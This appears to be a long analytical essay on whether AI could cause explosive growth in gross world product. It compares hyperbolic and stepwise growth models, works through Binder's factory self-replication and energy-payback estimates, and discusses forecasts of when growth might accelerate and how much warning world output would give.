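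Growth speeds up because the parameters change, with land playing a smaller role and technology improving faster. There is no ideas feedback loop, since both methods improve at rates that do not depend on population size. The model has no further method to switch to, so growth stays at 2% permanently. A modeller could add production by AI as another method, but would have to choose how fast it improves and when it becomes profitable, because the switch from farming to industry determines neither.

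Garfinkel's version of the single step is slower, lasting from about 1500 to 1900, and has several causes. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he attributes much of the growth before 1800 to wider trade and to crops that Europeans brought from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, which could grow on land unsuitable for wheat or rice. He sees this as an unusual event that could hide the normal pattern of growth.

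He describes the historian Robert Allen's explanation for the later part of the transition. Trade made English wages unusually high, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing there, and England had plenty of cheap coal to run them. Experience with these machines led to organised research, which kept growth going and spread to other countries. If this is what happened, faster growth resulted from a chain of particular circumstances, and nobody could use it to predict when another such chain might begin or how much it would raise growth.

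Garfinkel thinks a simple estimate should give better than even odds of at least one more jump, if one accepts that growth has already jumped twice in human history. This estimate uses only the number of jumps, not their dates or sizes. Someone who counts only the Industrial Revolution has even less evidence for an estimate. Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

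### Few transitions and many parameters

The shape of the output curve alone cannot show whether growth came in steps. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models technology as a collection of goods that people combine to make new ones. If goods never disappear, their number rises slowly for a long period, then reaches infinity in a finite time. But the paper notes that world output over the past two thousand years could also be explained by a low, constant growth rate that rose once, over a century or two.

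The same problem affects estimates of the curvature B. Garfinkel points out that if an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew steadily by 2% a year, a statistical test would still find B clearly above zero. In his own estimates from population data, B was not clearly above zero until about 1750. It was above zero for most earlier dates when he gave more weight to longer periods, but mainly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Farming began to spread in that period, so supporters of either account can claim it as evidence.

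In the series version, Hanson estimates the next speed-up from only three earlier ones, including the one from growing brains to growing output. Even if all speed-ups come from the same distribution, the next has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the previous three. Counting only the two speed-ups between human economies raises that chance to two thirds. The forecast of one to two weeks therefore has a much wider margin of error than the spread of those three would imply.

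Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft of Garfinkel's work, argued that the series version also needs too many parameters. Hanson's CES version has eight: a size and a growth rate for each of the three modes, and a value of *a* for each of the two transitions. Roodman's growth equation has three, plus one for the size of the random shocks. A formula with more parameters can fit a wider range of histories, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it. The theory also allowed many possible sets of three modes in advance, and the best-fitting set was only a small part of that range.

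Christiano added that three plain exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate rose over several centuries. He thought people took the series version seriously mainly because they were used to thinking of farming and industry as revolutions. Garfinkel replied that he did not expect a transition between two kinds of economy to follow the sum of two exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly around the world. Hanson's CES version allows for a gradual change, but needs its additional parameters to do so.

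If growth was not hyperbolic, Garfinkel finds it most likely that each era had irregular growth with a rough upper limit, rather than steady growth. This view does not go beyond the data, but it loses what made Hanson's version useful for forecasting. As Christiano observed, a theory of unpredictable revolutions is close to the claim that growth sometimes accelerates and may do so again soon.

Roodman objects that no compact equation produces a series of episodes. A theory of growth should show how the present state of the economy determines what happens next. Kremer's equations do this, because the current levels of population and technology determine how fast each grows. Hanson's formula instead gives output as a function of the date. Roodman notes that the sum of exponentials can be derived from a system of equations, but this brings back the problem that industry must have existed from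 the start.

The objection is strong against a regular series of modes but much weaker against a single step. Hansen and Prescott's equations produce a single step, as do other models that Garfinkel lists. In some of these, a rise in machines per worker makes education worthwhile for the first time. Nobody has provided a simple rule that would produce foraging, farming and industry in turn and could then be used to predict what comes next.

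### Did industry break with the past?

Roodman conceded that his model has trouble with the Industrial Revolution, since it underpredicts output in 1820, 1870 and 1913. The p-value for 1820 was about 0.1, meaning that the model would produce a result this far from its central prediction about one time in ten. On its own, this is weak evidence against the model. In the discussion with Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may be best seen as episodic.

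Roodman was also interested in Garfinkel's evidence from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists can estimate changes in a region's population by counting remains such as bones and charcoal from each period and correcting for the loss of older material. In most of the graphs Garfinkel examined, growth came in a short burst, often followed by a level or falling population, which looks more like a step than a slow acceleration. The researchers usually linked the burst to the start of intensive farming in that region.

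Christiano doubted that the method works when people change how they live, because they then leave different kinds of remains. He also noticed that most regions had some farming well before the burst, and suspected that researchers dated "intensive" farming from the rise in population itself. Garfinkel agreed that random variation around a smooth curve can produce similar bursts, and gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for deciding between the two accounts.

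He believes in a break mainly because foraging, farming and industrial economies seem different in kind. Foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much equipment. Farmers can clear land, keep animals and put up buildings, but they depend on energy from plants, wind and water. A waterwheel can power a mill beside the river, but before electricity people had no good way to store its energy or send it elsewhere. Fossil fuels and electricity removed this limit.

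Where industry began also seems hard to explain by population. China was about as advanced as Britain in the early modern period and had roughly thirty times as many people, but most economic historians think it was not close to an industrial revolution. Differences in growth between modern countries seem hard to explain by population too. By Garfinkel's estimate, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, although the two countries have much else in common. Bad institutions can hold growth back for decades, and removing them can raise it quickly.

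These examples show that population does not explain differences between countries, but a theory about the whole world allows for large local variation. In about a quarter of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE, growth took off before the year 1. Christiano therefore treats a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China as noise. Roodman adds that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and a larger population may try out more ways of organising a society. This makes the loop compatible with the history of institutions but also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any cause of growth can then count as an idea.

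Christiano also objected that if the differences Garfinkel listed, in energy, education, institutions, culture and research, had arisen independently, they would have arisen at different times and their combined effect would have been gradual. A sudden break needs a reason why they changed together. Garfinkel answered that historians generally think they did change within the same few centuries, and that one can accept this without knowing why. Allen's account connects several of the changes, though Garfinkel admitted that such causal chains are never fully satisfying.

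### When a small part overtakes the whole

Christiano proposed a view between the two accounts, in which growth is continuous but varies across places and activities. Occasionally a small group or industry grows much faster than everyone else. The world total hardly changes until this part becomes large, and then growth rises quickly. He considers farming the clearest example. The amount of foraged food stayed roughly the same, while the amount of farmed food kept rising until it was most of the total.

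The economic historian Anton Howes made the related point in the same discussion that an invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. Even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most people worked in farming.

The next table shows how this could work with AI. An automated part of the economy starts at 0.1% of output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest grows by 3%.

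| Year | Automated share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 22% | 13% |
| 20 | 65% | 33% |
| 25 | 92% | 46% |

The whole economy seems to leave one growth mode and enter another, although neither part has changed its growth rate. This is Hanson's sum of exponentials without the assumption that the fast part has existed for millions of years. It also doesn't require the two parts to differ in kind. A feedback loop could also raise the automated part's growth rate, which would make the change faster than in the table.

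Whether the fast part can keep its pace depends on what it needs from the rest of the economy. Hanson noted that many activities grow faster than the economy as a whole, but almost all slow down when the economy's size begins to limit them. A company that makes AI systems can grow by 50% a year while it buys a small fraction of the world's electricity and sells to customers who are still mostly human. Once it is a fifth of the economy, it needs power stations, mines and buyers that also grow much faster than 3% a year. The table is a reasonable guide if automation can supply these too. Otherwise, the automated part slows down long before it becomes most of the economy, and the world never reaches the new mode.

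## How fast growth would become

If AI speeds up the world economy, how fast the economy grows depends mainly on the growth rate at which the new phase begins and on the curvature B, which determines how much the rate rises as output grows.

### Restarting from today's rate

On a hyperbolic curve, 1/g falls by B every year. The time it takes growth to rise from a starting rate g₀ to 30% is therefore

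years until 30% = (1/g₀ − 1/0.30) / B

The next table is calculated from this formula and is not a published forecast. It uses 0.55, Roodman's estimate for the historical record, and 0.20 (0.196 before rounding), the value for a fully automated economy in which ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimated. The 7% rate is about what Roodman's curve predicted for 2020.

| Curvature (B) | Growth at the start | Years until 30% | Rise in output by then | Further years until the curve reaches infinity |
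|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3% | 55 | 66-fold | 6 |
| 0.55 | 7% | 20 | 14-fold | 6 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 12 | 7-fold | 6 |
| 0.20 | 3% | 153 | 126,000-fold | 17 |
| 0.20 | 7% | 56 | 1,700-fold | 17 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 34 | 270-fold | 17 |

If growth rejoined the old curve at today's rate, it would accelerate slowly, and the flatter curve of the AI loop would make it accelerate even more slowly. Similarly, when Davidson adjusted Roodman's model to start from the 3.5% growth of recent decades, explosive growth arrived about 40 years later than in the original.

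Explosive growth soon after full automation would therefore require a steeper curve or a higher starting rate. For growth to rise from 3% to 30% in ten years, B would have to be 3, meaning that each doubling of output would make growth eight times as fast. Kremer's highest estimate of B from the historical record was 1.43. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which reached infinity within six years, tracks several sectors rather than a single curve for the whole economy. In it, AI starts from its own recent pace, which is far above 3%.

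A higher starting rate is easier to justify, because cheap machine workers would raise growth even if technology stood still. But whether the result still counts as the old trend depends on the size of the jump. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If falling birth rates pushed growth below the curve and AI removed that obstacle, growth should return to the curve's rate for the economy's present size, which is 7% or slightly less. After another twenty years of 3% growth, output would be about 80% larger and the curve's rate would be a little under 10%. A jump to these rates would be a return to the old trend.

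A jump to 40% growth would not fit the old curve, on which an economy growing at 7% must become about 24 times as large before its growth reaches 40%. Anyone who expects such a rate within a few years of full automation is therefore predicting a new regime. If the ideas feedback loop then raises growth further, the restored-loop account describes only that later acceleration.

### A rising rate or a plateau

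In the series version of the new-regime account, growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. One that doubles every two weeks, close to Hanson's fastest forecasts, doubles 26 times in a year and ends it about 67 million times as large.

The table below, also plain arithmetic, compares a plateau of 41% with a hyperbola that starts at 10% and has a curvature of 0.55.

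| Year | Growth on the hyperbola | Output on the hyperbola (start = 1) | Output on the plateau (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.3 | 32 |
| 15 | 57% | 24 | 181 |
| 17 | 154% | 144 | 362 |
| 18 | 1,000% | 4,300 | 512 |

The economy whose growth rate plateaus is larger for about seventeen and a half years. The economy with hyperbolic growth then overtakes it, a few months before its own output would become infinite. For most of this time, the height of the plateau matters more than the continued rise in the other economy's growth rate.

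With the AI loop's curvature of 0.20, the two shapes would also be hard to tell apart at first. Each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before, and ordinary booms and recessions could hide that difference for several doublings.

### How quickly factories could copy themselves

The height of the plateau depends partly on engineering. If robots do all the work, the economy can grow only as fast as its factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate. His method takes data on what each industry uses up to make its product and how much equipment it needs, and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes into building more capacity.

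In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied this method to 2017 American government data on 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. His more technical series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. The table converts the growth rates from that series into doubling times in months. Each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

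| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Day and night, no stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

These rates are far above present growth partly because the mix of industries is so different. Much of today's capital consists of homes, shops and offices, which do little to produce more machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up about 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction about 20% instead of 5%.

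Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If it replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. The computing power needed to replace a worker is much less certain, because the estimates he uses span four orders of magnitude. He writes in his article that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference to growth. But the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show growth falling by more than 40%, which lengthens the doubling time at current operating hours from 15 months to about 25.

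The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which Binder calculated with a standard economic formula that weighs consumption now against consumption later. At current operating hours, this gives growth of about 26% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. The other two columns give about 38% and 77%. Binder thinks competition would push saving up. If two equal countries could each double their productive capacity in ten months by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its capacity after two years.

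The economy would not reach these rates immediately, because it would start with few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double (growth of 19% a year) and another two to double again (41% a year). Growth would accelerate during this period even without new ideas, because the mix of industries would be changing.

Binder's figures measure physical output rather than GWP, which gives a product less weight as it gets cheaper. He is right that expensive human services would not stop robots from building more robots. But those services could keep GWP growth below 30% even while the output of machinery doubled every year.

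One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips might hold everything else back, because their production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment needed, so the economy could compensate by building more chip factories. But a small share of spending does not show that production can expand quickly, since more money may not shorten the time it takes to build and master the most specialised machines. Another reader suggested partly getting round the problem by making more of the older types of chip.

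The other objection was that people would not want that many goods. Someone replied that factory owners might keep expanding their factories for an arms race, and the first reader answered that this is hardly a normal extension of today's economy. Ordinary demand could still support a lot of growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Demand could limit growth after that, but too late to prevent a first burst of explosive growth.

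Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculations assume that machines can already do all the necessary work.

Binder's main estimates may also be too low for an economy that has such machines. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he asked how much faster it could grow by choosing different production methods. Robots do not need offices, and equipment can be cheaper if it only has to last a few years. Some older methods also suit an economy where labour is cheap and machines are scarce. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton. With such changes, the doubling time falls to four to eight months if the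 economy reinvests all its output. This range is less certain because it combines several rough estimates and assumes that old and new methods would work well together.

### What delays do to fast growth

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces *a* dollars of output a year, all of it goes into new machines, and each new machine starts work after a delay of τ years. If machines never wear out, the growth rate satisfies

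g = a · e^(−g·τ)

Without a delay, g equals *a*, so machines that are ten times as productive make growth ten times as fast. With a delay, the improvement is much smaller:

| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 253 days | 360 days |
| $10 | 25 days | 95 days |
| $100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

If new capacity takes half a year to come into use, machines that are a hundred times as productive shorten the doubling time only about eightfold. The delay also weakens the feedback loop, because better technology no longer raises growth in proportion. A fixed delay, however short, keeps output finite at every date, because the capacity that comes into use today depends on what the economy produced before the delay, which was finite.

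Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Robot crews could work day and night, and governments could shorten approval procedures. Concrete would still need time to harden and furnace linings to cure, and chip factories would still need a period of adjustment before most of their chips worked.

Regulation could therefore limit growth without banning anything. If every new plant had to wait two years for a permit, an economy whose machines produced ten times their own value each year would still take more than seven months to double, and one whose machines produced only their own value each year would take almost twenty months. The wait would slow growth considerably, but not to below 30% a year.

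### How quickly power plants could pay back their energy

A power plant's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 units a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that relies on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to make new ones.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that present solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, including the energy used by the industries that supply it. This alone means that a solar-powered economy could not double in less than 13 months. To see how far better engineering could lower this limit, he designs a system that replaces solid panels with a thin plastic film that machines roll out across the ground. The film has to last only one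 year, because a fast-growing economy would soon have far more new panels than old ones. With batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days.

The factories that make the film, cables and batteries need energy too. When Binder includes that energy and supply-chain delays, the shortest doubling time for the energy system is between about ten days and a month. Hanson's forecasts of roughly nine to sixteen days for the next growth mode are at or below the fast end of this range. To match those forecasts, every other industry would have to grow nearly as fast as power generation, even though robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar film does.

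The design also depends on parts that nobody has proved at scale. A battery catalyst that must work for a year has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Confirming that it lasts could take the full year, unless a shorter test is reliable enough. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Faster thinking does little to speed up such experiments, so they could slow new technology long before they slowed the construction of familiar machines.

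Raw materials set another limit. At about five times the world's present energy use, the design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost, and other designs might avoid caesium. Oil is the more serious problem for the economy as a whole. Binder estimates that the construction needed to quadruple the economy would use up most oil reserves. An economy that switched to solar power with present methods could still grow, but its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

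### Growth far outside past experience

No large economy has come close to growing by 30% a year, but Davidson argues that past growth would have been a misleading guide before. World growth had never exceeded about 0.3% a year before 1750, so anyone relying on it would have ruled out 3%. This is a good reason not to treat the historical maximum as a limit, but it is weak evidence that growth will rise further, because the same argument could have been made in 1900 and growth has not approached 30% since.

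Davidson also points out that 30% is only about three times China's average growth rate during its four decades of rapid growth, which made its economy more than thirty times as large. China's experience shows that hundreds of millions of people can adapt to rapid change, and that a country can build homes, roads and power stations very quickly even with human workers. But China was catching up with richer countries, helped by sales to a much larger world economy, and the whole world cannot grow that way.

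Besides bacteria, Davidson mentions phytoplankton, microscopic ocean algae, some of which may double every day. Fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days, and a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that engineered organisms might multiply as quickly, then merge into larger biological robots that build ordinary factories. Binder thinks algae are a poor guide to how fast an economy could grow, because they cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances. The commenter's idea would avoid part of this objection by using organisms only to make workers, but it depends on biotechnology that does not exist.

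People's ability to adjust may limit growth in some parts of the economy more than others. Davidson notes that individuals cope well with a 30% rise in income. Learning new work, moving house or changing the law every few months would be much harder. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's study, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. Whether GWP growth passed 30% would then depend on how much of the AI systems' activity people paid for.

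### Why every hyperbola must end

A common objection to hyperbolic models is that they predict infinite output on a definite date. The economist Robert Solow remarked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any limit is quite different from saying it will do so "before Christmas".

Davidson replies that scientific models often work only within a certain range. Newton's mechanics is accurate for cars, even though it fails at speeds close to that of light. There is also a clear physical reason for the growth loop to stop. Once an economy uses its limited resources in the best possible way, further investment can no longer raise output much.

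Not all models of accelerating growth reach infinity. If machines do all production while technology improves at a fixed rate, the economy grows at s·A − δ, which is the output reinvested per dollar of machines minus the rate at which machines wear out. This growth rate rises with A but is finite in every year. If A improved by 1% a year in the earlier example of an automated economy growing at about 3.3%, growth would take about 144 years to reach 30%.

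This answers the claim that a model is worthless if it predicts an infinite value, but it does not show that growth would follow the curve long enough to become explosive. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that it would not, because more efficient technology leads people to use more energy in total, and physical limits tighten quickly. Such limits certainly exist, so the question is how much growth they allow.

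Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Binder's figures imply an increase of about 330-fold if his solar film covered all land. The next table shows the growth rate each curve would reach before the economy used up this energy, if energy use rose in proportion to output.

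| Curve | Growth when energy use is 330 times today's | Growth when energy use is 3,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.55, starting at 3% | 73% | 245% |
| B = 0.20, starting at 3% | 9% | 14% |
| B = 0.20, starting at 10% | 31% | 48% |

On the flatter curve, an economy restarting from today's growth rate would run out of sunlight on Earth before growth became explosive. To prevent this, output per unit of energy would have to rise at least 40-fold, or the economy would have to expand into space. An initial jump to 10% growth would leave enough energy for explosive growth, but only just on the lower estimate.

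Technology may stop improving before energy runs out, in which case growth would stop accelerating and settle at a constant rate of s·A − δ. That rate could be very high, since even present methods might allow output to double in about a year if society reinvested all of it. Growth that fast could not last, because an economy that doubled every year would use up a 3,000-fold increase in energy in less than twelve years. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could provide a billion times more, enough for only another 30 doublings.

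Physical limits also apply to ordinary growth. If energy use rose by 3% a year, it would reach 3,000 times its present level in about 270 years. Explosive growth would reach such limits much sooner, but their existence is not an argument against explosive growth in particular.

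## When growth would speed up, and with how much warning

Forecasters have used several methods to estimate when explosive growth would start. Some extend the historical curve of GWP until growth passes 30% a year. Others estimate when AI will be able to replace workers, or count how many times output doubled before the growth rate last changed. Which of these methods to trust depends on which of the two accounts of growth is right.

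### Dates from the historical curve

Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Growth would pass 30% a little earlier. Davidson used the same model to calculate a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

This range is narrow because the economy of 2019 is already close to the end of the curve. When Roodman started his simulations in 10,000 BCE instead, the median date for infinite output was 1527, and individual simulated histories differed by thousands of years. The range also depends on the equation being right and staying right. Such dates can be wrong. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues published a curve in which world population became infinite in November 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

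Roodman's model gives early dates for explosive growth for two reasons. It assumes that the growth rate rises with output, and it treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck, so growth should return to the model's curve almost at once. Davidson's variant keeps the first assumption but starts from the actual growth rate of about 3.5% and treats that rate as normal.

He divided history into periods in which gross world product grew by a factor of 1.6, and calculated the ratio of each period's average growth rate to that of the period before. To project growth, he multiplied the current growth rate by one of these ratios, picked at random, and repeated this for each later period. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. If it rose by exactly that much at every doubling, an economy growing at 3.5% in 2020 would pass 30% growth about 65 years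 later.

The variant's median date for explosive growth is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. The early end is close to Roodman's, because a few large increases in a row could still bring explosive growth within two decades, but the late end is centuries later than his. Davidson also tried giving older data less weight, so that growth around 1820 counted about half as much as growth around 2000. This moved the median to about 2090 and left a 15% chance that growth never becomes explosive.

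He thinks Roodman's dates are too early and his own too late, because he expects growth to return at least partly to its long-run trend. His result also depends on data from the distant past. Explosive growth by 2100 remains his central prediction if he removes the data from before 1300, but not if he removes the data from before 1600. Someone who believes growth stepped up just once, with industrialization, could reply that the older data only show how slow growth was before then.

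Supporters of the restored-loop account can't accept any of these dates as they stand. Roodman's curve describes an economy in which more output still leads to more workers, and Davidson's variant changes only the starting speed. On their account, growth could not start to speed up until AI replaced human workers. Davidson gives the example of a thirty-year wait for such AI, which moves his median from 2082 to about 2110.

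That date is probably too late if the AI arrives on time. It assumes that the AI takes thirty years to appear and that growth then takes about sixty more to climb from today's rate to 30%. But cheap machine workers could raise growth well above today's rate without any new ideas. Elsewhere in the same study, Davidson expects AI that can do any remote job to bring explosive growth within years rather than decades. If he is right, the date depends much more on when AI arrives than on the shape of the old curve.

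### When AI could replace workers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly estimates when AI will automate AI development. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, rather than the length of the tasks AI can complete, because nobody knows what task length would be enough to replace the engineers.

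A larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. Roughly, a company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

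The group changed its forecast after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence that matters most for extending the trend.

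Others are less confident. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the new forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters rely too much on tests that are tidier than real work. It cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research tasks AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had implied.

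The restored feedback loop requires machines that can replace people across production as well as research. An AI could replace AI researchers without being able to run a hospital's accounts or build a power station. Automated researchers might soon design machines that can do such work, but companies would still have to manufacture and install them. So a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 does not imply that explosive growth will start that year.

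### What Davidson estimated in 2021

In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance that AI able to do any remote job would arrive by 2080, early enough in his view to cause explosive growth by 2100. He combined three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| When the necessary computing power might become affordable | 50% | 70% |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 15% |
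| Comparison with earlier technological developments | 15% | 15% |

The weighted average is about 44%, which he rounded to 45%. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27%. He then added a small amount for explosive growth without such AI, to reach "about 30%".

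In the conclusion of the same study, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth "above 10%". He multiplied two lower limits: a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. The 10% is a minimum he thought he could defend, while his best guess for the probability of explosive growth is 30%. He warned that on another day his best guess might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

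These estimates are more than five years old. If the AI were certain to arrive by 2080, rather than 45% likely, the result would rise to 60%, roughly double his estimate. Faster progress in AI could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about how the economy would respond, which forecasts of AI capabilities do not address.

Economists' forecasts were far lower. Davidson cites a 2018 survey in which no expert gave more than a 10% chance that growth in world income per head would average above 6% a year until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. The organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not ask specifically about explosive growth. An average below 6% is also compatible with explosive growth late in the century, since seventy years at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average only about 5%. But the experts' other answers fitted a distribution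 that makes explosive growth extremely unlikely, so they probably did not have such a late change in mind.

### Counting doublings instead of years

The series version of the new-regime account can give a date for the speed-up without a forecast of AI. Hanson noticed that output grew by a few hundred times during each growth mode, which he said "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. In his three-mode fit, foraging lasted about two million years and farming about seven thousand, but output doubled a similar number of times in each, 8.9 in foraging and about 7.6 in farming. If industry lasts a similar number of doublings, one can calculate when it should end.

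When growth would speed up depends on when industry began and how quickly output doubles. In Hanson's three-mode fit, industry begins to dominate only in 2020 and doubles output every 6.3 years. In his sum of four exponentials, industry becomes the largest part of the economy in 1903, and output has doubled about 6.4 times since. The table gives the dates when growth would speed up if industry lasts between 7.6 and 8.9 doublings.

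| Start of industry | Time per future doubling | Next mode begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.3 years | about 2068 to 2076 |
| 2020 | 23 years, roughly the present pace | about 2195 to 2225 |
| 1903 | 23 years | about 2055 to 2085 |

By another of Hanson's measures, industry has already raised output at least 590-fold, or just over nine doublings. On that count, industry has lasted for more doublings than either earlier mode, and the next mode is overdue. The count for foraging is no more certain. It falls to only three doublings before farming if it starts from the estimated half a million people alive around 750,000 BCE instead of the ten thousand alive two million years ago.

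Christiano suggested a looser rule, in which growth has some chance of accelerating during each doubling of output. Output doubled about 26 times across the foraging, farming and industrial eras, and the growth mode changed twice, so a simple estimate of that chance is about 8% per doubling. At 3% growth, output would double a little over four times in the next hundred years, which gives roughly a 30% chance of another acceleration. The chance would reach 50% after about two hundred years. Because the estimate rests on only two past changes, the true figure could easily be 1% or 25% per doubling.

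This rule gives later dates than Hanson's method because the industrial mode does not become more likely to end as it gets older. Hanson's earlier dates assume that modes last a similar number of doublings, and two completed modes are little evidence of that.

In both methods, slower growth postpones the next acceleration. Roodman describes a conventional view in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, so each doubling takes at least 28 years. At 1% growth, a doubling would take 70 years. If a shrinking population slowed growth that much, a forecast that growth will accelerate after one or two more doublings would no longer place the acceleration within most people's lifetimes.

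The single-step version has no interval between jumps from which to estimate a date, so a supporter would have to rely on forecasts of a particular technology. Such forecasts can miss a change that nobody expects. Davidson doubts that an economist in 1600 could have imagined the events that later raised growth so much. He put the chance of explosive growth this century from something other than AI at about 2%, with simulated human brains as one possible cause.

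### How much warning GWP would give

If nobody knows when an acceleration would begin and people watch world growth for signs of it, the time they have to prepare depends on how growth spreads through the economy. The following figures are simple calculations, not published forecasts.

If the whole economy follows a hyperbola with a curvature of 0.55, the time needed for growth to rise from 5% to 30% is

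(1/0.05 − 1/0.30) / 0.55 = about 30 years

Output would grow about 26-fold during those years. People would have time to change laws, train workers and correct mistakes while growth was still in the range fast-growing countries have experienced.

Suppose an automated sector produces 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. World growth reaches 5% when the sector makes up about 2% of output, and 30% when it makes up about 28%. The sector grows by a factor of 1.94 each year relative to the rest of the economy (2/1.03), so world growth takes 4.4 years to rise from 5% to 30%.

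World growth of 5% might not alarm anyone, because the world economy grew at about that rate in the 1960s. The table therefore also gives the time left once growth reaches 8%.

| How growth speeds up | Time from 5% to 30% | Time from 8% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, curvature 0.20 | 83 years | 46 years |
| Whole economy, curvature 0.55 | 30 years | 17 years |
| Small sector growing steadily at 50% a year | 9 years | 6.5 years |
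| Small sector doubling every year | 4.4 years | 3 years |
| Small sector starting at 50% a year, with its own feedback loop | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

In the last row, the sector again starts at 0.1% of output, and its growth follows the AI loop's curvature of 0.20, the same weak curvature that gives 83 years in the first row. The warning is short because the loop begins in a small part of the economy that is already growing fast. By the time the loop is visible in world output, the sector is growing much faster still.

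A short warning would not show which account is right, because a new growth mode and a restored loop that starts in one sector can both take over within a few years. The restored-loop account implies decades of warning only if the loop runs through the whole economy and starts from close to today's growth rate.

The sector calculations assume that no shortage of electricity, materials or customers slows the sector's growth, and that its prices do not fall relative to other prices. If AI services became much cheaper each year, their share of GWP would rise more slowly than their quantity, and the warning would be longer.

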